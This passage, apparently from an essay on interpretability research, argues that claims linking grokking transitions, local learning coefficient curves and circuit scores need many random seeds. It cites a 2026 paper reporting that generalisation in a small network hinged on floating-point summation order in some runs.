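The tests would need many seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that for one seed in six, whether a network with about 12,000 weights generalised depended on tiny rounding differences from the order in which the computer added numbers. It recommends treating a dramatic transition in a single run as a hypothesis to refute. The same caution should apply when an LLC curve and a circuit score turn at the same step.
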